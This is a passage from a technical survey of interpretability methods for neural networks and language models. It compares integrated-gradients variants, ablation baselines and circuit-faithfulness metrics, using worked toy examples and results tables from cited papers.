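Dhamdhere and colleagues call their definition of conductance mathematically natural, but do not claim that it is the only definition that satisfies a set of axioms. Their experiments on an image classifier gave mixed results. Conductance correlated at 0.79 with the effect of removing single filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern), while the slope at the input times the activation correlated at 0.92. They argue that removing filters one at a time favours the simpler measure. When they trained new classifiers on only the five filters ranked highest by each measure, average accuracy was 69% with conductance and 57% with the simpler measure.

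Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well attribution scores predict the effect of ablating a group of units in a handwritten-digit classifier. In the first layer, the average error was 457.9 for the path integral and 457.3 for a single slope times the change in activation. Following a path made no practical difference in that layer, though they warn against relying on a single slope in other networks.

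### Four sets of attributions for one product

Let the output of the small network be F = h₁·h₂, which rises from 0 to 1 as x does. The slope of F is h₂ with respect to h₁, and h₁ with respect to h₂. Conductance follows the parabola and gives

h₁: ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/3,  h₂: ∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a similar formula, which later papers call IG-inputs. They also move the input in a straight line, but they average the slope along the path and then multiply that average by the unit's total change. For h₁ this again gives 1/3. For h₂ the average slope is 1/2 and the total change is 1, so the attribution is 1/2. The two attributions sum to 5/6, which violates completeness.

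The missing 1/6 is the covariance between the slope and the unit's speed. As x rises, h₂ moves faster and F becomes more sensitive to it, so multiplying the average slope by the average speed gives too small a value. The formula is correct for units that move at constant speed, such as h₁. Numerical error can also hide the gap. With the five steps that Hanna and colleagues use, their sum gives 0.44 for h₁ and 0.60 for h₂, a total of 1.04.

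*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) interpolates the hidden activations themselves. This method, IG-activations, averages the slope as a unit moves from its baseline activation to its actual one. The result depends on what the other units do during that move. If h₁ and h₂ move together, each has an average slope of 1/2. If each moves alone while the other stays at its final value of 1, each has a slope of 1 throughout.

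| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, units moved together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Marks and colleagues write their formula for a single unit. Taken literally, it keeps the other units at their values on the original input, which gives attributions of 1 and 1. But the amount of computation they report grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model, not with the number of units. Hanna and colleagues likewise describe a few runs for each group of units that the model computes in parallel. Each run must therefore cover all the units in a group, so the units must move together, and the method gives 1/2 and 1/2.

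The units in a group do not depend on one another, which is how Marks and colleagues justify the shared runs, but shared runs can still give different results from separate ones. Neither h₁ nor h₂ depends on the other, for example, but the output multiplies them, so moving one changes the slope for the other.

The difference matters because Marks and colleagues want to approximate the effect of replacing one unit's activation and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. In the example, replacing either unit's activation with 0 lowers the output by 1. Moving one unit at a time would recover this effect exactly, given enough steps. Moving both together splits a single change of 1 between them. The effects of separate replacements generally don't satisfy completeness, so a method that matches them generally won't either.

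The methods also disagree about units whose activation is the same at both ends of the path. If h₂ were x − x², it would rise and return to 0, and F would be 0 at both ends. IG-inputs and IG-activations both give h₂ an attribution of 0, because its total change is 0. Conductance gives −1/6 to h₂ and 1/6 to h₁. So a unit with the same activation on both inputs can still have non-zero conductance, because its activation changes along the path between them.

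### How much the path matters on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues tested their method on six tasks. Each task pairs sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet" with corrupted versions such as "The key on the cabinet", which provide the baseline. They score each connection between components by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the average slope at the receiving one. They keep the most important connections as the circuit and give the others their activations from the corrupted sentence. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit performs like the full model, and 0 if it performs like the model on the corrupted sentence.

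IG-inputs matched or beat edge attribution patching, which uses only the slope at the original sentence. The gaps were largest on subject–verb agreement and on naming the category a word belongs to. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits found by edge attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 connections, partly because the method missed the connection from the word vectors to the first MLP.

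Using several points also makes it possible to measure importance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The divergence reaches its minimum at the original sentence, so its slope there is zero, and using the slope at that point alone would assign zero importance to everything.

The exact shape of the path mattered much less. On the three tasks where Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps, three were enough for high faithfulness, and the slower method of Marks and colleagues worked about as well as IG-inputs. Averaging the slopes at the two endpoints also worked well, and IG-inputs beat it only on subject–verb agreement. For h₁·h₂, this average gives exactly 1/2 and 1/2, because the slopes of a product change linearly along a straight line. If a model's components interact mostly in pairs, sampling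 points between the endpoints adds little.

IG-inputs did not reliably estimate how large an effect replacing an activation has, but its scores correlated better with the real effects than the single slope's did, and it found more of the top few dozen connections. On one task, completing "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name, circuits based on actual replacements quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8. Both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, and none of these paths closed the gap.

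### Turning the axes of a hidden layer

Pixels are a fixed set of features, but an activation is a vector that can be described using any set of perpendicular axes. *Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses this fact to argue for a straight path from the baseline to the actual activation when attributing between layers. It starts with four standard axioms, including completeness and linearity, and adds a requirement of consistency under changes of coordinates. If the axes are rotated so that one points from the baseline to the actual activation, only the coordinate on that axis differs between the two, so it should get the whole attribution and the others should get none. According to the post, only integrated gradients (IG), which uses the straight path, meets all five requirements.

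IG passes this test because a straight path remains straight when the axes rotate. But if the analyst reapplies the method in the new axes, every path method without reversals also passes. The other coordinates start and end at zero, so a path without reversals must keep them at zero throughout. The Shapley–Shubik method also passes, because only one coordinate changes.

The requirement singles out IG only if we also assume that the path stays fixed when the axes rotate. Under this assumption, an analyst who raises h₁ first and then h₂ would have to keep the same bent path after the rotation. Along that path, the second of the new coordinates moves away from zero and then returns to it.

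With this assumption, the post's proof works. It uses a function shaped like a ridge above the straight line:

F = s · exp(−z·d²),

where s is the distance travelled in the direction of the line, d is the distance from the line and z is a positive number. Let L be the length of the line, so F rises from 0 to L. On any path, the coordinate along the line gets the integral of exp(−z·d²) over s. This equals L if the path stays on the line and is smaller if it leaves. By completeness, the remaining attribution goes to the perpendicular coordinates, which should have received nothing. The remainder is never negative for a path without reversals, so averaging several paths cannot cancel it.

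The post restricts the choice to such paths using Friedman's theorem on cost sharing, which also needs the positivity axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues supplied. A more serious limitation is that the argument covers only linear changes of coordinates, while the step from one layer to the next is usually nonlinear. The path that conductance uses is straight in the input but curved in the hidden layer, so it meets the requirement only in the input. In general, no single path can meet it in both. An analyst who accepts the requirement for every layer therefore needs a separate straight path in each, as in IG-activations, and can no longer follow one change of input through the whole model.

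Some layers also have preferred axes. In an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would mix the neurons and change the form of this computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) think this is why individual neurons make good units for circuits. The argument from rotation is therefore more convincing for the residual stream than for MLP neurons.

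One commenter on the post rejects completeness and doubts that any sensible method can satisfy it. The reply is that numbers without some bound of this kind can hardly be called attributions. The commenter has a point if an analyst wants to know what happens when one unit is replaced, since the right answers for h₁·h₂ are then 1 and 1.

### Baselines that agree between layers

Apollo Research concedes that its argument does not determine the baseline. Zero, the seemingly natural choice, is inconsistent across layers because zero activation in one layer does not generally produce zero activation in the next. The sigmoid function, for example, turns 0 into 1/2. The average activation has the same problem. If x is equally often −1 and 1, the average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 1, but an input of 0 gives x² = 0. With averages as baselines, the attributions to one layer therefore don't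 add up to the changes measured in the next.

Taking the baselines from a counterfactual input avoids this inconsistency. If the baseline in every layer is the model's activation on "The parent", the baselines are consistent across layers because they come from the same run. The explanation then covers only why the model treats "The parents" differently from "The parent".

The baseline can decide which unit ranks highest, as with the two-pixel whale. With a baseline of zero, a neuron that has the same activation on both sentences can get a large attribution because it pushes the output towards "are" in both. With the counterfactual sentence as the baseline, IG-activations gives that neuron zero attribution, because its activation does not change with the subject's number.

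Arora and colleagues found circuits for subject–verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence patterns. They used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. The baseline was the counterfactual sentence in one experiment, but they used zero in another because much real text has no obvious counterfactual. Even with the zero baseline, the method still required some knowledge of the contrast, because the output compared the two verb forms.

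In both experiments, circuits made of MLP neurons were much smaller than circuits made of the MLP's outputs, which are mixtures of those neurons. With the counterfactual baseline, they were about 100 times smaller. The neuron circuits were smaller with either baseline, but the two baselines may still select different neurons.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide the output more finely, among routes through the network, each a chain of connected units from input to output. They multiply the slopes along each route and integrate the product as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline. Adding up the contributions of all routes through a hidden unit gives its conductance, and adding up those of all routes from an input feature gives its IG attribution. Completeness holds at each level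 of detail.

Their toy network computes d = a + b − ab. The input a affects d directly and through a hidden unit c. At a = −1 and b = 2, with both inputs starting from 0, the direct route contributes −1 and the route through c contributes 1. These contributions cancel, so the attribution to a is zero even though a affects the output through both routes. Liu and colleagues found similar cancellations in a classifier of handwritten digits, where one neuron was strongly active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for that digit. Large positive and negative contributions offset each other among the 16,384 routes onward from that neuron.

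Whether such effects cancel exactly also depends on the baseline. If b is already 2 at the baseline and only a starts from 0, the direct route in the toy network still contributes −1, but the route through c contributes 2, so the attribution to a is now 1. Splitting a unit's attribution by route shows opposing effects that can't be seen in the total.

### Replacing the path with a linearized model

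Arora and colleagues also compared IG-activations with RelP, a method that needs no path. RelP runs the model normally but treats parts of it as constants when it computes slopes:

- **Normalization** divides an activation by a measure of its size, and RelP holds this divisor constant.
- **Attention** takes a weighted average over words, and RelP holds the weights constant.
- **The SiLU function** multiplies a number by a factor that depends on that number, and RelP holds the factor constant.

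The MLPs still multiply pairs of numbers, and RelP halves the slopes at each product. Otherwise, the attributions would count each product twice. For h₁·h₂ from a zero baseline, both slopes are 1, so halving them gives attributions of 1/2 and 1/2, the same as for the joint straight path.

Arora and colleagues prove that RelP satisfies completeness, but only for the zero baseline, so the proof doesn't cover their main experiments, which use counterfactual baselines. Completeness can fail when the baseline isn't zero. For example, if h₁ and h₂ both rise from 1/2 to 1, their product rises by 3/4. RelP gives each unit half the slope of 1 times the change of 1/2, which is 1/4, so the total is only 1/2. The straight path gives each unit 3/8, which adds up to the correct total of 3/4.

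RelP does not require choosing a path, because a linear function gives the same attributions on every path. The analyst instead has to decide which parts of the model to hold constant. The scores then depend on how the model computes its output, so RelP violates implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does.

For subject–verb agreement with the counterfactual baseline, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and RelP beat IG for almost every type of unit. RelP needed one backward pass, the computation that yields the slopes, while IG needed ten. RelP also beat IG with the zero baseline. One exception was a learned set of features for the residual stream, where RelP brought no improvement.

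Its lead is less clear on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests circuits made of larger components. Arora and colleagues report how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so a lower score is better. The results are for Llama 3.1, and the tasks are choosing the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a benchmark of science questions.

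| Method and baseline | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One slope, mean | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| One slope, counterfactual | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs, counterfactual | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations, counterfactual | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
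| RelP, counterfactual | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method on this benchmark, but its average score ties that of a single ordinary slope. It scores highest outright only on the ARC challenge questions. They also report the score of the best of several RelP versions, which gives it a small advantage.

Switching from the mean baseline to a counterfactual one cuts the single slope's average from 0.15 to 0.08. Following a path from that counterfactual does not lower the average further, and IG-activations is twice as far from the ideal score. Part of the counterfactual's advantage may come from the test, which also replaces excluded components with their counterfactual activations. As with deleted pixels, this favours attributions that use the same replacement.

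These results differ from those on GPT-2 small, where IG-inputs clearly beat the single slope on several tasks and IG-activations did about as well as IG-inputs. The evidence does not support using the same path for every model and task.

### Learning the ranking instead

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train the ranking of components directly. Each component has a score that starts at zero. Every training step draws a circuit size at random and sets each component to a mixture of its current activation and its activation on a counterfactual input. Components with higher scores stay closer to their current activation. The method then adjusts the scores to strengthen the model's preference for the original answer.

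At the start of this procedure, all scores are equal, so every component has the same mixture of counterfactual and original activations. The random circuit size sets how far this mixture is along the path from counterfactual to original. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent from equal scores gives, on average, a weighted form of IG, shifted so that the mean score is zero. Further training changes the ranking to improve the circuits, which moves it away from IG.

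On MIB's public test set, the learned ranking significantly outperformed all the methods tuned for comparison, including IG-inputs and expected gradients. On the official leaderboard, it scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Unlike the scores in the table, the leaderboard score is the average faithfulness over circuit sizes, and higher is better.

Faithfulness measures how strongly the circuit prefers the original answer compared with the full model, so it can exceed 1. An average of 5.6 means the circuits exaggerate the model's preference more than fivefold. The measure in the table penalizes any distance from 1, so such circuits would score at least 4.6 on it, far worse than a random ranking. The training objective rewards the same exaggeration. The leaderboard therefore shows that the method finds components that can produce the behaviour, but not that the circuits reproduce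 the model's own output.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues criticize the leaderboard's measure for this reason and because large circuits dominate it. They propose counting how often a circuit still scores the original answer above the alternative, with more weight on small circuits. Their method does well on that measure too.

They also point out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to their method, because the method learns only a ranking and does not satisfy completeness. The analyst chooses a training objective instead of a set of axioms. The method still needs a baseline, since every mixture in training contains activations from a counterfactual input, and a different counterfactual could lead to a different ranking.

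## Zero, mean, resampled and mask baselines inside language models

To check the components that gradient attributions shortlist, researchers usually turn to ablation, which replaces an activation with a baseline value and measures the change in output. If the activation is a, the baseline is b and F is the output as a function of that activation, then

effect of the component = F(a) − F(b).

This comparison uses only two endpoints and needs no path, because completeness gives the same total, F(a) − F(b), for every path along which only this component changes. The analyst's main remaining choice is the baseline.

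In activation patching, the baseline value comes from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The analyst then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris".

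Attribution patching avoids a separate run for every component by using the slope of the output at the original activation:

effect ≈ (slope of F at a) × (a − b).

This is the single-slope method that tied with RelP on the circuit benchmark, and it is exact if F is linear between a and b.

Even without a path, the analyst has to choose the state of the other components. Suppose the output is 1 if components A and B are both active and 0 otherwise. On the original input both are active, and on the altered input neither is. If we start from the original run and patch in A's altered activation, the output falls from 1 to 0, so A has an effect of 1. If we start from the altered run and restore A's original activation, the output stays at 0, so A has no effect. The results for B are the same. If either component alone were enough to produce an output of 1, restoring A would have an effect of 1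 and removing it would have none.

Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures noising and denoising, and warn that they are not symmetric. Noising measures the last step of a path that changes one component at a time, and denoising measures the first. With two components, averaging a component's noising and denoising effects gives its Shapley–Shubik attribution, which is 1/2 for each component in both examples.

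### Six replacement values

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | What if the component contributed nothing? |
| Mean | Its average over a dataset | How much does the output depend on the way this input differs from the average? |
| Resample | Its value on a randomly drawn input | What if the component responded to some other input? |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a chosen, similar input | Does the component carry the difference between these two inputs? |
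| Gaussian noise | Its value after adding random noise to the word vectors | Which activations restore the answer when the input is unclear? |
| Optimal | The constant that best preserves the model's predictions | How well could the model do if the component carried no information about the input? |

Many papers also call the counterfactual version "resample ablation". Gaussian noise usually goes with denoising, where the analyst restores original activations one at a time in the noisy run. Heimersheim and Nanda report that this method is very sensitive to the amount of noise, because the model can still produce the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker.

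Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input, and a word's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is twice that output. Zero ablation lowers the logit from 10 to 0, an effect of 10. The component's mean output is 5, so mean ablation has no effect. Resample and optimal ablation also have no effect.

Both answers are correct. The component adds 10 points to the logit on every input, so it contributes nothing to differences between inputs. An engineer who wants to delete the component needs the first answer, while a researcher who wants to know why the model treats the Colosseum differently from the Louvre needs the second. However, the 10 depends on where zero lies on the scale of the component's output, which is the usual weakness of a zero baseline. Shifting that output down by 5 and adjusting the logit's constant term to compensate would leave the logit unchanged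 but reduce the measured effect to 0.

Now suppose the component outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, so the logit is 8 or 12. Mean ablation always sets the logit to 10, with a squared error of 4. Resampling gives the right logit half the time and is off by 4 otherwise, so its average squared error is 8. Neither replacement contains any information about the current input, but resampling has twice the average squared error because half the time it inserts the activation from the other kind of input.

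In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call this extra damage spoofing, to distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the component carried. Mean ablation can also cause spoofing. For example, if a component outputs −1 or 1 equally often and the rest of the model squares that value, replacing it with its mean of 0 changes the model's output from 1 to 0. The output stays at 1 if the replacement is a resampled value or a constant 1.

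Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. Li and Janson prove that no other input-independent replacement does less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is an average of the damage each constant does, which can't be lower than that of the best constant. The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the current input and may still contain useful information about it.

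Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should complete with "Mary". For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11% of the effect under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the effect measured by the older methods.

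This follows from their definitions, but those definitions favour one of the questions in the table. Under them, all 10 points in the first example would count as spoofing, although the engineer has good reason to care about those points. Their result on ranking components is more informative, because optimal ablation guarantees a small effect but not a good ranking. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.83 for resample and mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. An analyst who trusts counterfactual prompts but can't construct them for a task therefore has a reason to use optimal ablation.

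The optimal constant also depends on the objective used to fit it. Li and Janson fit it to the full model's predictions. *MIB* (2025), the circuit benchmark paper, also starts from the mean and improves the constant by gradient descent, but it minimizes the language-modelling loss on the task's dataset. This constant could make the model better at the task than it was with the component intact.

### Does a circuit have one score?

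Researchers test a circuit by keeping its components and ablating the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated such tests on three published circuits with different ablation methods. The best known of these circuits performs the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small. When its discoverers replaced the other components with averages over prompts containing three different names, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name.

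When Miller and colleagues used activations from single prompts instead of averages, the score was systematically lower. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole components, but not when they ablated connections. Ablating connections gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the circuit's original description. Averaging over more prompts also gave higher scores.

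The second circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resample ablation its accuracy was 0%, worse than the 33% expected from guessing. The replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer, which is a clear case of spoofing. Miller and colleagues point out that the original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not the full circuit, so the 0% score does not refute them.

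A low score might mean the circuit is wrong or the test is unsuitable. To separate these possibilities, Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the correct circuit with that method includes the connection. Resampling preserves the information because positions are the same in every input, so the correct circuit with resampling omits the connection.

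Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with three automatic methods based on resampling, compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, and concluded that all three methods were inadequate. But all three were perfect when measured against the resampling circuit. The connection is like the component that always outputs 5. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether the researcher counts keeping track of positions as part of the task, which can't be determined from the program's source code. Similarly, with zero ablation, the circuit for GPT-2 small has to include the decision to output a name at all. With mean ablation, that decision is treated as given, and the circuit covers only how the model picks the right name.

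Miller and colleagues go further and argue that a different ablation method might have led researchers to a different circuit, and so to a different algorithm. The step from a different circuit to a different algorithm needs more evidence. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits contained different connections, but in the four larger models a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues varied the inputs rather than the baseline, but their warning that circuits with different connections can perform the same computation applies to baselines too.

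Circuit scores still depend on the baseline in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, and tests the circuits with counterfactual activations. On the task of filling in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, the circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B score 0.00 when averages replace the counterfactual activations, while a circuit for Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92. The paper's explanation is that sensitivity to the baseline grows with the number of ablated connections. If that is right, the choice of baseline most affects the scores of small circuits, which researchers prefer.

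It also matters whether the baseline used to test a circuit matches the one used to find it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) looks for attention heads that help a model with low-resource languages, using a method that measures activations relative to their mean. When it repeats its tests with zero ablation, the circuits' faithfulness varies more. The paper uses zero ablation only as a robustness check, partly because it does not fit the mean-based search method.

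### A conclusion that survived

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a circuit is specific to its task. They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find circuits made up of whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and circuits made up of individual MLP neurons. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They define the specificity gap as the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss when the other tasks' circuits are ablated.

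Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments, then repeated them with mean ablation, averaging over altered inputs from the task being tested.

| Circuit | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Components, found with IG-inputs | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, found with RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, found with IG-inputs | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
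| Neurons, found with RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

With either baseline, neuron circuits are specific to their tasks and component circuits are much less so. Across pairs of tasks, the losses under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for components and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons.

The rerun also makes it less likely that the component circuits look unspecific merely because they include components with constant outputs. A component that outputs the same thing on every input, like the one that always outputs 5, could be necessary for all six tasks without computing anything specific to a prompt, in which case zero ablation would damage every task. Mean ablation leaves constant outputs in place, yet the gap for components found with IG-inputs barely widens. The shared components therefore seem to carry information that varies between prompts, although replacing many activations with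 averages at once may also put the model in a state it never normally enters.

Individual numbers were less stable than the overall pattern. Li and Subramani define a circuit's necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating it instead of a random set of similar components, as a share of the model's original accuracy. For the neuron circuits that RelP found in Llama-3.2-3B, necessity fell from 0.48 with zero ablation to 0.39 with mean ablation, and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the instruction-tuned version. Li and Subramani changed the baseline only in the test. Both search methods kept altered inputs as their baseline, so we can't tell from the rerun whether a search with another baseline would have found the same circuits.

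### Circuits and the model's mistakes

A circuit that reproduces a model's right answers may still fail to reproduce its wrong ones. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. On the task with John and Mary, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. On the documentation task, a small attention-only model choosing among 14 possible arguments made 3,536 mistakes in 10,000 prompts. The table shows the agreement rate on right answers minus the agreement rate on wrong ones, in percentage points. ACDC and Edge Pruning are automatic search methods.

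| Task and circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, found by hand | 84.3 | 50.5 | 90.0 |
| Names, ACDC | 85.5 | 66.8 | 91.6 |
| Names, IG-inputs | 57.4 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
| Names, Edge Pruning | 86.9 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Documentation, found by hand | 41.3 | 8.2 | 39.1 |
| Documentation, ACDC, 129 connections | 14.4 | 15.4 | 41.9 |
| Documentation, ACDC, 52 connections | 37.6 | 17.1 | 39.8 |
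| Documentation, IG-inputs | −3.8 | 0.0 | 29.9 |

On the names task, all four circuits reproduce the model's right answers far better than its mistakes, whichever baseline is used. The gaps remain when Zhang and colleagues match each mistake with a right answer about which the model was equally uncertain, though their size then ranges from 22 to 88 points.

The circuit found by hand reproduces 15.2% of the model's mistakes with mean ablation, 40.6% with resampling and 10.0% with optimal ablation. Resampling mainly makes the circuit err more often on close calls, whether or not the full model erred on them. There are only two possible answers, so we can use matched prompts to compare how often the circuit picks the wrong name when the model is wrong and when it is right. These rates are 40.0% and 28.7% with resampling, 14.8% and 5.1% with mean ablation, and 10.2% and 1.6% with optimal ablation.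 The difference is about 9 to 11 points in all three cases, which suggests that the higher figure for resampling is not evidence that the circuit explains the model's mistakes better.

On the documentation task, the choice of ablation reverses the result for the IG-inputs circuit, which reproduces mistakes slightly better than right answers with mean ablation but reproduces right answers better by 29.9 points with optimal ablation. For the circuit found by hand, the gap between right answers and mistakes shrinks from 41.3 points with mean ablation to 8.2 with resampling, mostly because its agreement on right answers falls from 77.1% to 47.2%.

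Optimal ablation may make a circuit look better in these tests than it is. Zhang and colleagues train the constants for all the excluded components together to bring the circuit's predictions as close as possible to the full model's, so some of the agreement could come from the fitted constants rather than from the circuit.

They also used mean ablation to choose 63 more pairs of an attention head and a sentence position, which they added to the hand-found circuit. On new prompts with mean ablation, the additions raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on right answers by 0.4 points. With resampling, the gain in reproduced mistakes was about a third as large, from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on right answers also rose.

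### A baseline learned in training

The same choice arises at the model's input, where a vector of numbers called an embedding represents each token (a word or part of a word). Ordinary language models learn to predict the next token from real text, and that training doesn't give them a way to represent a missing token.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses the embedding of a special mask token as the IG baseline for Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model. Such a model learns to restore text in which a random process has replaced some of the tokens with the mask token. The share of masked tokens varies from almost none to almost all, so the model gets extensive training on masked text. The paper describes the mask embedding as a learned representation of "no information at this position".

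This is a better justification than most baselines have, but the mask stands for an unknown token, not an empty space. The model has learned to infer masked words from the words around them. If a text mentions both "Paris" and "the capital of France", masking either one may change little because the other supplies the same information. The baseline therefore measures how much a word adds to the rest of the text, and two words that duplicate each other can both score near zero.

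Next-token models lack a learned mask, but a counterfactual sentence is still a valid baseline for measuring a contrast, which is often what the analyst wants. Madsen and colleagues also mention earlier work that fine-tunes a model to handle masks. This makes a mask baseline available, but the attributions then explain the fine-tuned model, not the original.

Training does not support the stronger claim by Madsen and colleagues that the route from the mask to the actual token is "a path of states the model was trained on". Training replaces whole tokens with the mask, so at each position the model receives either the embedding of a real token or the embedding of the mask. At a masking rate of 50%, about half of the tokens are fully masked and none is half masked. The training data therefore contains no point strictly between the mask's embedding and that of "Rome".

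The points between the mask and token embeddings can change the attributions. Let x₁ and x₂ be 0 when a token is masked and 1 when it is present. The functions x₁·x₂ and x₁·x₂² give the same output for all four combinations of masked and present tokens, so training on those combinations cannot distinguish them. Yet when both tokens move together from masked to present, IG divides the credit equally for the first function and gives twice as much credit to x₂ as to x₁ for the second. A trained network may well behave smoothly between the embeddings, but training on the endpoints does not guarantee it, so this would need to be checked.

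Madsen and colleagues' printed formula moves only one token's embedding. If the other tokens stay fixed, completeness makes the exact score equal to the change in output when the mask replaces that token, regardless of the model's outputs in between. Elsewhere, the paper defines input attribution as this same change. Two runs of the model, one with the token and one with the mask, give this number directly and use only the kind of input the model saw in training, while summing gradients along the line between the two embeddings can at best reproduce it.

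If all the tokens move together from baseline to input, the slopes between those endpoints affect how integrated gradients (IG) divides the change in output among the tokens. The Shapley–Shubik method uses only combinations of masked and present tokens, so two functions that agree on those combinations get the same attributions, even if they differ in between. But it needs far more runs of the model than IG.

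## One direction for one concept: what linearity fixes and what it leaves open

Ablation usually replaces everything that a component outputs. Researchers who study a single concept, such as whether a text is in French, would rather change only the part of an activation that carries it. They often take the average activation on inputs with the concept, μ₁, and the average on inputs without it, μ₀, and use the difference v = μ₁ − μ₀ as the concept's direction. They then apply one or more operations to an activation h:

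- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction, giving h + αv.
- **Probing** predicts the concept from a score, w·h + b. The weights w usually come from training on labelled examples.
- **Projecting out** subtracts the part of h that lies along v.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss a study by Arditi and colleagues of how language models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector to activations at its original length, so doubling the vector would have doubled the change. They also projected the same vector out of activations, which gives the same result whatever the vector's length. They took both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but argue that the first supports a claim about a vector and the second a claim about a line.

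### Four claims with one name

The linear representation hypothesis comes in four common versions.

| Version | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Constant displacement | Changing the concept moves the activation by about the same vector on every input |
| Linear readout | A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, plus a constant, predicts the concept |
| Superposition | An activation is a fixed vector plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature |
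| Flat subspace | The concept occupies a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space |

One version can hold without another. Suppose an activation is (0, y) without a concept and (1, y²) with it. A probe that reads the first coordinate always detects the concept correctly, but the displacement isn't constant, since adding the concept moves the activation by (1, 2) when y = 2 and by (1, 6) when y = 3. The last version also covers concepts that need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle within a plane.

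### What survives a change of coordinates

We can describe the same activations in new coordinates, h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix that may rotate, stretch or shear the space, and t is a shift. Straight paths stay straight, because each point on the line between two activations stays the same fraction of the way along it. As with the shifted unit earlier, the mean of a dataset moves with the activations, but zero maps to t. A straight path from a mean or a counterfactual activation is therefore the same path in any such coordinates, but a straight path from zero generally is not.

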